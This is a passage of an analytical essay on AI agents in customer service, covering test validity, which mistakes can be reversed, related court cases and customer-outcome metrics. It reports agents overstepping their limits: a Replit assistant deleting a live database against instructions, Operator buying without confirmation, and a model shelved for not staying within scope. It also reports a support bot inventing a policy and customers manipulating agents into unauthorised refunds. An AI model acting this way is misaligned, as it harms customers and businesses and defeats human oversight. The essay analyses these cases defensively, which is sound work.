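A more basic problem is that the customers are simulated. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 of the original tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

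The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. They gave names and order numbers without being asked, and rarely complained when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, about half of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study based on the shop and airline test, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

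Zhou and colleagues then asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. The participants judged a third of the conversations that passed the database check to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of those that failed it to be successes. The 70.6% may be due in part to faulty tasks, since Zhou and colleagues used all 50 airline tasks, including the faulty ones. But a customer may also be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, or not know that the agent has recorded something wrongly. A shop that measures its agent only by customer satisfaction would miss both kinds of error.

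The participants were also only pretending to have a broken coffee machine. A real customer who has waited a week for $180 may write less clearly and lose patience sooner. The 63.6% figure comes from one model on a test with known faults, so it is not a live error rate.

### Which actions go wrong

A database check counts all failures equally, whether the agent needlessly passes a customer to a representative or refunds the wrong person. The first mistake wastes a few minutes, but the second may lose the shop $180 for good, so a company needs to know how many of its agent's failures are of each kind.

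Rabanser and colleagues checked the airline conversations against four rules. The agent must not make unauthorised changes, must charge or refund the correct amount, must verify the customer's identity, and must resist attempts to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules far less often, and serious violations were rare. A language model judged the conversations, though, and may have made mistakes.

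Software can help with this weakness. If the shop's refund tool takes the amount from the order instead of letting the agent enter it, the agent can't get the amount wrong, although it can still refund the wrong order.

Agents that work in business software can also reveal confidential data. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, developed *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test that covers customer service, sales and other business work, including dealings between companies. Some of its scenarios check whether an agent recognises that a request would disclose confidential data and withholds it. Nobody can fully reverse a disclosure, and a test that checks only the final records would miss one that leaves the database unchanged. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) addresses this by scoring forbidden actions, unintended changes to records, and disclosures without an identity check separately from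 task completion.

Newer tests also measure whether an agent can tell when not to act. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) presents one that checks whether an agent has established the relevant facts before it takes any consequential action. In some cases the right response is to investigate and then do nothing. For the $3,000 water damage claim, the agent would have to read the plumber's invoice before paying or refusing, and do neither if the invoice didn't show the cause. The same paper describes AgentAbstain, which tests whether agents refrain from irreversible actions when they should, including cases where the reason to stop emerges only partway through the task.

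Scoring reversible and irreversible actions separately requires sorting them first, and people don't always agree on how. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools that AI agents can use on a five-level scale of reversibility. Their draft ratings differed from the tools' existing labels in 118 of the 481 cases they could compare. When a reviewer working with an AI settled on ratings for 148 tools, only 75 matched. *POLAR* (2026) gives the highest score to an action that another action can fully undo, a lower score to one that the company can only partly make up for, and zero to one that nobody can reverse. An action with a time limit counts as reversible only until the limit passes, so a pending refund would score well until the money leaves.

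### Customers who push, and agents that overstep

Most simulated customers seek only what their instructions specify, and those instructions don't include cheating. Real customers can manipulate an agent into actions it has no authority to take, such as paying a refund outside the policy or changing someone else's account. A good score with cooperative customers doesn't show how an agent handles manipulation, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded adversarial attacks from their study.

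A customer who wants to cheat can also try more than once, and needs only one success. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. If an agent wrongly agrees to 1% of improper requests, a customer who makes 50 has about a 39% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. A shop can reduce this risk by limiting how often one customer may ask, and by making its payment tool reject refunds outside the policy, whatever the agent has promised.

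Requiring approval for the actions that are hardest to undo may also help. Waghmare and Sufi applied their scale to 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. A rule based on their scale would have held that action for approval in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that only separates reading data from changing it would have held it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the scale-based rule added nine requests for approval. If those results hold in customer service, a company could block many manipulated actions without giving its reviewers too many requests to handle. But 29 attacks is a small sample, and the reviewers would still have to notice that something was wrong.

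Agents sometimes exceed their authority without anyone manipulating them. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's confirmation. In September 2026, Reuters reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

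None of these systems answered customers, but they are another reason for a shop to build its refund limits into the payment tool as well as the agent's instructions.

### From a test score to a live error rate

The formula for setting approval limits uses p, the chance that a given action is wrong, which can't be read directly from a test score. The most consistent agent on Princeton's corrected airline tasks failed in about 17% of attempts. If a third of those failures were wrong payments (an invented share), p would be about 6%. With reviews that cost $2 and catch half of the errors, the limit for refunds would fall from $100 to about $70. If only one failure in 20 were a wrong payment, the limit would rise to nearly $500, so the kind of failure can matter more than the overall score.

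Live results would be better evidence than any simulation, but the public figures from Klarna, Lemonade and Intercom come from the companies themselves. None of the three companies gives separate error rates for messages, payments and refusals. A company that wants these rates will probably have to measure its own by having people review random samples of each kind of completed action.

The insurer could do part of this before launch by giving the agent 500 old claims, without the outcomes and with the payment tool disconnected, and having experienced claims handlers judge each decision. Running each claim several times would show whether the agent's decisions are consistent. The agent can't get answers to its questions from old claims, so this test works best for decisions that depend mainly on the file. For conversations, Zhou and colleagues suggest first using simulated users to compare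 agents, then checking a smaller set of tasks with real people.

Besides the AI's error rate, the company needs to know how often its representatives make the same mistakes. Yao and colleagues did not test human representatives on their tasks. For the bank tasks, two reviewers checked every task and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. This shows that a careful person with the right documents can succeed, but not how often a busy representative would.

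Human service is also far from perfect. In Alibaba's drafting trial, customers came back with the same problem after 38% of chats with representatives. Some may have returned for reasons other than a representative's error, such as a parcel that was still late. Still, a 17% failure rate on a hard test looks less alarming than it would if representatives solved every problem the first time.

A fair comparison would give representatives and the AI the same cases, without telling graders whether a person or the AI made each decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, a company would need about 430 decisions from each. To detect a difference between 2% and 3%, it would need about 3,800 from each. Most shops would have enough refund cases, but few would have enough allergen questions. Even a lower error rate would not justify letting the AI pay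 refunds alone if more of its mistakes were wrong payments.

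## Can a sent message or a settled claim be undone?

The formula for approval limits includes u, the share of a loss that someone later recovers. In the earlier invented figures, u was 80% for a reply about a delivery, zero for a refund and 10% for a refused claim. Real values vary with how soon somebody notices the mistake and what the customer has done by then.

Drafts are the easiest to undo, although a draft can still influence what the representative writes, as GPT-4's did with the cancer specialists.

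### A message the customer has acted on

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was an email to a customer, who may act on it before anyone can correct it. Jake Moffatt acted on a wrong message from Air Canada in November 2022. On the day their grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

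Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return flight five days later, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada would not pay it. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update might help later customers, but it would come too late for Moffatt, who had already flown.

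Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

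To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on its website. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check them against each other.

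Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference between the full and reduced fares, which he calculated as 650.88 Canadian dollars. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt was probably underpaid by $10.) The award came 15 months after Moffatt first applied. It covered the extra fare, but Moffatt could no longer choose not to fly, and had said they would not have flown at such short notice at full price.

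The ruling has limited reach. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as Lerners LLP's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* explains, and it decided this one on written evidence without a hearing. Business Law Today points out that the ruling is not a court decision, and ID.nl notes that it does not automatically apply in the Netherlands. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company with a suitable clause might do better. Still, other judges could easily reason the same way. Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for their pre-programmed tools.

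A quick correction may also come too late. In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when they asked why, an AI support bot called "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a security feature. Cursor had no such policy and was looking into a bug.

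Users shared the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative posted a correction on Reddit three hours later. One of the company's founders then apologised. Although the correction came quickly, someone who had cancelled and stopped reading the discussion might never have seen it. None of these accounts gives the number of cancellations.

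Sam's email wrongly told customers that they could not do something they had paid for, and some of them left instead of arguing. The email promised nothing, and because it involved no payment, no refund limit would have stopped it.

### When a mistaken promise binds the company

A company can also owe a customer money under a contract its AI made, even if nobody at the company knew about the contract at the time. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal discusses a 2007 English case about software that quoted for insurance and issued the policies automatically. The English court held that these policies bound the insurer even while it was unaware of them. An insurer whose AI settles the $3,000 water damage claim could be bound in the same way.

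In English law and systems based on it, a promise is normally a contract only if each side gives something. The policyholder who accepts a settlement gives up the rest of her claim. The customer with the broken coffee machine may give nothing in return for the promised $180, especially if the shop didn't owe her a refund. But if she threw the machine away because of the message, she might have a claim like Moffatt's for the resulting loss.

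A company may try to escape a contract by arguing that it made a mistake. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, tried this and lost. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update a program that supplied most of the exchange's buy and sell offers. As the offers ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

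The best price available was 10 bitcoins per ether, about 250 times the going rate. The seller, a trading firm called B2C2, had programmed its software to ask for that much when it had too little market data. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

The court held that Quoine breached its contract by reversing the trades. Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". A risk warning on its website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found nothing in the contract that let Quoine cancel these trades on its own. A company may therefore have no right to undo an action even when it is technically able to.

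Quoine's argument about mistake failed for two reasons. First, the mistake has to concern a term of the contract, such as the price. The two customers had agreed to buy at the best available price, and their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The judges compared this with an English case from 2008, in which an employee settled a shipping claim after getting the date a ship was unloaded wrong. The other company noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement stood.

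The second reason was that B2C2 didn't know about the mistake. One side's mistake about a term makes a contract void only if the other side actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If the other side should have known but didn't, Singapore's courts can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. The judges noted that English authorities seem to reject this wider rule.

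Under these rules, the insurer in the kitchen floor example would often be bound by its AI's offer. If the AI offers $30,000 on a $3,000 invoice, the mistake is in the amount and the policyholder almost certainly knows it, so the insurer should be able to get out of the settlement. If the AI offers $3,000 because it misread the date of the leak and treated the policy as still in force, the mistake is about the circumstances. The settlement then probably stands even if the policyholder noticed the mistake, provided she did nothing to mislead the insurer. Insurance law may, however, require her to be more open than ordinary contract law would. When an AI misreads a file or a policy, the mistake is likely to be of this second kind, which is harder to undo.

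When both sides use software, it is less obvious whose knowledge counts. The Singapore judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Companies don't usually run language models that way, and no programmer chooses a model's replies in advance, so the test would be hard to apply if a customer's AI agent negotiated with the company's. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented, and Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) contrasts his approach to algorithmic trading with the majority's.

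### Money that has left the account

A company can often demand a mistaken payment back. According to the Singapore judges, it has to show that the recipient benefited at the company's expense and that the benefit was unjust. If the AI refunds the same $180 twice, the second refund should qualify. But a valid contract seems to prevent such a claim, so an insurer whose AI has agreed to a binding settlement probably can't recover the money just because the AI misread the file.

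The share of a refund that a shop can recover depends partly on the amount, even though the action is the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a representative spends half an hour asking for each refund back, at a cost of $15, and that 40% of customers repay. On the $180 refund for the coffee machine, the shop recovers an average of $72, or $57 after the cost, so u, the share recovered after costs, is about 32%. On a $40 refund it recovers an average of $16, or $1 after the cost, so u is close to zero. At 32%, the average saving from reviewing the $180 refund falls from $3.60 to about $2.46, which is still slightly more than the $2 cost of the review.

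The 40% would not apply to everyone. An honest customer may repay but resent being chased, and in some countries she can object that she has already spent the money in good faith. A thief won't answer, so a company may be least likely to recover the payments it most wants back. Goldman mentions the risk of a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return.

### A refusal that nobody contests

Refusals look easier to reverse than payments because the company still has the money, but it will pay later only if someone gives it a reason to look again. Some of the best figures on how often this happens come from American health insurance.

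*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Its figures are for claims made after treatment by in-network providers.

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers refused the claim | About 85 million | 100% |
| Patients appealed to the insurer | At least 262,982 | 0.3% |
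| The insurer changed its decision | About 90,000 | 0.1% |
| Patients appealed to an outside reviewer | At least 5,881 | 0.007% |

The third row is an estimate based on KFF's finding that insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that patients appealed. The rate calculated from KFF's own counts is 63%, which would raise the number of changed decisions to about 97,000.

About a third of appeals succeed, but the share of all refusals that were wrong is probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Many refusals are also routine. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims, made up 25% of the recorded reasons, and a lack of medical necessity only 5%. Even so, if 1% of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong, there would be about 850,000 uncorrected mistakes, roughly nine times as many as appeals corrected.

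Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure.

Appeals seem to succeed more often when insurers refuse to approve treatment in advance. *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (employercoverage, 2026) summarises a later KFF analysis of requests for advance approval in 2025. Insurers refused an average of 18% of requests and reversed an average of 43% of the refusals that people appealed. These mistakes are also harder to undo, because a patient may go without the treatment while waiting.

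The figures cover refusals by both people and software, so they show how rarely patients contest refusals, not how often AI wrongly refuses. They suggest that 10% is a high guess for the share of wrongly withheld money that customers recover, although a household would fight harder over a $3,000 floor than over a $40 blood test. If the true share is 1%, the average saving in the approval formula from a quick review of the refused claim rises from $54 to $59.40, well above the review's $2 cost in either case.

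### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Paying a claim later does little for someone who needed the service at the time. This is part of the problem in a lawsuit over nH Predict, software used at the American insurer UnitedHealth. The lawsuit concerns care after a hospital stay for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, which is public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Georgetown Law describes the plaintiffs as the estates of patients whose coverage for this care was cut off.

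They sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to refuse care (AGG, *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*). The software projects how many days of care a patient will need. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projection. If that is accurate, a person could have signed every decision and still had little freedom to disagree with the software.

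UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says that staff use the tool as a guide to tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The judge dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that has told customers that people decide can therefore face a lawsuit over automated refusals, even where no statute requires a person to make the decision.

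The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017, but not the source code for nH Predict. The documents cover staff incentives, the work of the company's internal AI review board, and whether UnitedHealth designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The order also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the software in 2019. The increase doesn't show that the extra refusals were wrong or that the software made them.

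The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth had just asked to add a defence concerning prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs, who want damages partly for premiums they say were too high, objected that the defence came too late. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients.

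If the plaintiffs win, the money could repay a family that paid for nursing home care out of pocket, but it can't help a patient who went home without rehabilitation and has since died.

### Designs that make actions easier to undo

A company can delay its messages so that it has time to cancel them. Suppose the shop's AI sends 100 emails an hour and starts telling every customer to throw the faulty product away. If the shop holds each email for ten minutes and notices the mistake after half an hour, it can stop the last 17 emails, but 33 have already gone. With a half-hour delay it could stop all 50. The delay should therefore be at least as long as the shop usually takes to notice a mistake, and it only helps if someone is looking for mistakes.

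A half-hour wait is tolerable for email but not for live chat. In chat, the AI could immediately send a less committal reply, such as "We have your photos and will confirm your refund by noon", while the shop checks the rest. A customer who reads this is less likely to throw her machine away, though she still has to wait for her answer.

Holding a payment protects the money in a similar way. Safin and Balta point out that their write staging needs a payment system that can create a provisional record and make it final later. If the system can't do this, the company has to build a separate queue, which adds delay. Cancelling a pending refund saves the shop the full $180. But if the AI has already told the customer the money is on its way, she may have bought a new machine. Its message should therefore say that the refund is pending and could still change.

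The company also needs the legal right to cancel. The judges in Quoine said that the traders had chosen "not to bargain for a right to review, confirm or invalidate" their automated contracts. A shop that wants this right should put it in the terms that customers accept before they buy, though consumer law may limit which sales it can cancel.

With provisional credit, the customer gets the money straight away and the company keeps the right to take it back. American banks commonly do this when a customer reports an error in an electronic payment and the investigation takes more than ten business days. An insurer could advance the household $1,000 to dry out the kitchen while it investigates the leak. This spares the family most of the harm of waiting, but if the claim is invalid, they may have already spent money they now owe. Store credit is easier to take back than cash if the customer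 hasn't used it, but the family couldn't use it to pay a plumber.

An insurer can recheck refused claims without waiting for customers to appeal. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims of $3,000 each, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If 1% of the wrongly refused customers appeal and all of them win, one customer gets paid. If a second person rereads all 1,000 files and catches a third of the mistakes, 33 customers get paid. At ten minutes a file and $30 an hour, the review costs $5,000, or about $150 per corrected refusal.

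The insurer could save time by reopening only some refusals, such as those where new evidence has arrived or where reviewers have found a mistake in a similar claim. Whether it reopens some or all, it should do so within days. A household whose claim is refused may borrow money within weeks, and paying the claim after that won't cancel the loan. Adding interest would help, as it did for Moffatt, who got $36.14 in interest.

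Correction notices do the same job for messages. If the shop logs what its AI tells each customer, it can write directly to those who were misinformed instead of posting on a forum as Cursor did. Telling them the right policy prevents further harm. It also protects the shop, because a customer who has read the correction can't reasonably keep relying on the first message. A correction alone doesn't help someone who has already thrown her machine away, so her notice has to include an offer, such as paying the $180 anyway. Air Canada found that linking to the right policy in the original message is not enough.

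Customers need records too, because a company may not find its own mistake. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, but 35 of the 100 companies in a Consumentenbond study, reported by ID.nl, gave customers no way to save theirs. Emailing every customer a transcript would be a cheap remedy.

In *GoEX*, Patil and colleagues (2024) propose a more general scheme for AI agents. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to approve it in advance, particularly when the action is computer code. Their software therefore lets a person undo what the agent has done, and limits the possible damage from actions that can't be undone.

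Many of the changes a customer service AI makes to a company's own records would suit this scheme. A representative can look at a changed delivery date or a pending refund and reverse it if it is wrong. The argument is weaker for messages, because a sent email has the same words as the draft, and the representative learns nothing new until the customer replies. For messages and completed payments, the company has to limit the damage instead. If an AI can issue at most 20 refunds an hour, each of up to $60, a fault that someone notices after three hours can cost no more than $3,600.

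An undo button restores only what the software controls. If a thief changes the address on a customer's account and has a replacement coffee machine sent there, a representative can restore the old address with one click, but the courier may already have delivered the machine.

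## How customers fare when an AI answers or decides

The fourth factual dispute is whether customers gain or lose when AI does more without a person. The sides disagree partly because they count differently. The resolution rate, which vendors of customer service AI advertise more than any other figure, can hide the customers their software has failed, and a company can't correct mistakes it doesn't know about.

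### How a customer who gives up becomes a success

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent, Fin, resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "that helped", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for anything more. According to Intercom's help page, a frustrated customer who just leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and the company using Fin pays for it.

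Fin normally passes a customer to a person if it detects frustration, and Intercom doesn't charge for the handoff. Intercom also doesn't count a resolution if Fin asks a question and the customer never replies, and it cancels the charge for a resolution if she later returns to the same conversation for more help. But some companies have Fin collect information before it hands a customer over. If she asks for a person, Fin asks for details instead and she stops replying, Intercom still records a resolution.

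The rate also excludes customers who ask for a person before they ask a question, because it covers only conversations that Fin had a chance to resolve, according to Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*. That is fair when judging the software, but it makes the rate a poor measure of the service. Suppose 1,000 customers write in and 100 ask for a person straight away. Fin resolves 603 of the other 900, which is 67%, the average Intercom most recently reported. If 250 of those 603 customers thanked Fin, 200 left satisfied without saying so and 153 gave up, Fin helped 45% of the people who wrote in. Apart from the 67%, these figures are invented, because the published average doesn't separate confirmed resolutions from assumed ones.

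Some vendors and companies quote a deflection rate, which is an even looser measure. Fin's rate includes customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting badly to one.

Repeat contacts are a better test, but they can also mislead. Fin's recontact rate is the number of customers who return soon after a resolution divided by the number of all conversations, including those Fin never resolved. If Fin resolves 500 of 1,000 conversations and 50 of those customers come back the next day, the rate is 5%, although 10% of the customers whose conversations it resolved came back. The rate may also miss customers who give up on the chat and call instead. A post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), asked about this.

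Software can also judge whether each customer got the right answer. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns that most vendors use their own AI to grade their own work, which is a conflict of interest when the bill depends on the grade. Fin recommends independent scoring, though it also promotes its own score. A buyer could avoid the problem by asking a random sample of customers, a week after their cases were marked "resolved", whether they got what they needed.

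### What Dutch customers reported

The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond surveyed more than 10,000 members of its panel, and over three-quarters of them had contacted a company by chat in the previous six months. Nearly all of those reached a chatbot first, usually not by choice. Of the members who had used a chatbot, 71.2% got no answer or help from it, 17.7% got partial help and 10.3% got an answer or help.

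That 10.3% and Intercom's 67% can both be true because they describe different software. De Ondernemer, a Dutch business publication, quotes the researcher Wiep Hamstra as saying that chatbots sold as AI often still work from fixed pairs of questions and answers. Such a bot repeats its options when a question doesn't fit. Panel members could hardly have told old bots from new ones, since only 14 of the 100 companies that Consumentenbond examined clearly stated that they used AI.

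The panel isn't a random sample either. People who volunteer to answer a consumer association's questions may be more critical than most, and a bad chat is easier to remember than a quick answer about opening hours. Some members did praise chatbots for their speed on simple questions. The 71.2% could also include members whose chatbot promptly passed them to an employee who solved the problem, because the question was whether the chatbot helped.

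The survey also has no figure for human service. Some of the Dutch customers probably had problems that an employee would not have solved either, since many of Alibaba's customers came back after chats with representatives too.

Consumentenbond's check of the 100 companies is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on who joined the panel or what they remember. Sixty-four of the companies had a chatbot. At 34 companies, customers couldn't see in advance that they could switch from the chatbot to an employee. Fewer than half of the chatbots always made it clear when they had not understood a question or had no answer. The chatbot of the energy company Essent did make this clear, and offered to find an employee.

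Some of these obstacles are deliberate. Niek Hogenboom, whose company sells a competing kind of AI, told De Ondernemer that businesses choose how many steps a customer must go through to reach a person, and that some bots are there to keep customers away from staff. Sandra Molenaar, the director of Consumentenbond, complained in a 2026 press release that chatbots have in many cases become an obstacle to human contact.

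### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Managers who trust such figures can misjudge how many people they still need. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

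Klarna started hiring people again because quality was poor, whereas Commonwealth Bank had misjudged how much work would be left for staff. That is easy to misjudge. Suppose a call centre takes 10,000 calls a week averaging six minutes, or 1,000 hours of talking. A bot then handles 2,000 of the simplest calls, which used to last three minutes each. Calls to staff fall by 20%, but their work falls by only 100 hours, or 10%. If 600 of those callers ring back and each needs six minutes with a person, the saving shrinks to 40 hours, or 4%, which a slightly busier month would cancel out.

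The public dispute didn't settle whether the bot handled calls poorly or demand rose for another reason. Either way, customers would have waited longer if the 45 people had left.

### Bad news from a machine

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, compared how people react to offers from an AI and from a person. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI, but they responded more favourably to a person when the offer was better than expected.

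Garvey and colleagues explain this by the intentions people see behind an offer. A customer whose ride home costs three times as much as the ride out may think a human employee is greedy, but she tends not to think that of software. She also gives software less credit for a generous offer. People attribute stronger intentions to an AI that looks more human, so they give it more credit for a good offer and more blame for a bad one.

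They advise managers to use AI to deliver bad news, including rejections, and people to deliver good news. This reverses the rule that AI may approve a claim but only a person may refuse it. They also acknowledge an ethical problem, since a company could use AI to get round customers' resistance to poor offers.

If this carries over to refusals, an insurer's usual measures become less trustworthy. A household that would have argued with a representative about its kitchen floor may accept the same refusal from software. The insurer would then see better ratings and fewer complaints, and the few appeals that correct its mistakes would become even rarer. But the experiments dealt with offers, and someone who has paid premiums for years may well fight over $3,000 whether a person or software refuses her claim.

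Customers may also object to dealing with an AI at all. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as much as proficient workers, but disclosing at the start that they were chatbots cut purchases by more than 79.7%. In Tannenbaum's own trial, on 20 websites with staffed chat, 11.26% of customers who engaged with an openly disclosed AI went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. The results may differ because people have become used to AI since 2019, or because a loan feels riskier than a purchase such as a sofa. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the AI, so the trial's result needs independent confirmation. A purchase also doesn't show that the customer was well advised.

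### Which customers do worse

An average can improve while a small group fares much worse. Suppose 5% of a bank's customers write in a second language. After the bank introduces an AI, the share of customers who have to contact the bank again rises from 30% to 45% in this group but falls from 30% to 28% among everyone else. The overall share still falls, to just under 29%.

There is little evidence on how older customers, people in debt or second-language speakers fare when an AI answers or decides. Consumentenbond published no breakdown by age. Alibaba's trials compared kinds of chat and the skill of representatives, but results were not reported separately for any of these groups. Claims about them therefore rest mostly on reasoning from how the systems work.

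AI could help or hurt second-language speakers. A modern language model can answer in the customer's own language at any hour, which few call centres can do. But a customer whose name a voice bot mishears may never get past the identity check. Hamstra argues that an employee on the phone hears when a caller is elderly or stressed and adapts, while a chatbot can't. This is her judgement, not a measured result, and it applies better to scripted bots than to newer voice systems. She also mentions customers with unusual questions, such as whether a shop admits guide dogs. A scripted bot that can't answer that question fails blind customers in particular.

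Customers in debt may need to reach a person sooner than others do, which is why the Dutch regulators' draft guidance singles out such cases. They may also be too ashamed or exhausted to ask twice. If they leave after a useless answer, their conversations count as resolved under Intercom's definition, so the success rate can rise when the people least able to insist on help give up.

The best measurements are of customers who become frustrated. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* takes 11,069 chats that Alibaba's AI agent started, sorts them into four groups, and compares each group with similar chats that human representatives handled from start to finish.

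| What happened in the chat | Share of chats | Change in rating, out of 5 | Change in repeat contacts within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| A representative stepped in first | 12.3% | −0.52 | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | −0.93 | Up 6 points |

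When the AI couldn't solve a problem, representatives could rescue the chat, though these chats took about 19% longer. Representatives did much worse with customers who were already annoyed. The software tended to flag these chats late, and representatives sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalated chats. The researchers suspect that the representatives saw little hope of repairing the damage.

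Some of this gap would exist without the AI, because everyone in the fourth group had become frustrated, while the comparison chats, though otherwise similar, included calm customers too. Even so, the results favour letting customers reach a person before they lose patience.

### Drafting, sending and resolving

**Drafting** helped some customers and harmed others, depending on which representative they got. In Alibaba's drafting trial, Ni and colleagues found that the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points out of five for the fifth of representatives with the lowest earlier ratings. For the fifth with the highest, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and increased repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. A company could keep most of the benefit by offering drafts to the staff who need them and not to its best representatives.

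The tool also reduced customers' work, as they wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. According to Ni and colleagues, repeat contacts didn't fall overall because the tool didn't change what Alibaba allowed its representatives to offer. Customers got much the same result, but more quickly and pleasantly.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, compared a language model with the existing scripted bot at the company T-Tech. The model answered questions about a referral programme and could read customers' records but not change them. The company randomly assigned about 35,000 conversations to the model or the bot.

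The model closed 80.8% of conversations without a person, up from 63.3% for the old bot, while repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the model's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. Customers therefore seem to have gained from the change, and dissatisfaction with scripted bots is weak evidence against newer ones. But these figures don't compare the model with human agents, and closing a conversation still didn't always solve the problem. Only 19.2% of conversations reached a person, so even if all of those led to another contact, at least 12% of the conversations the AI closed must have done so too, assuming the repeat-contact rate covers the same set of conversations.

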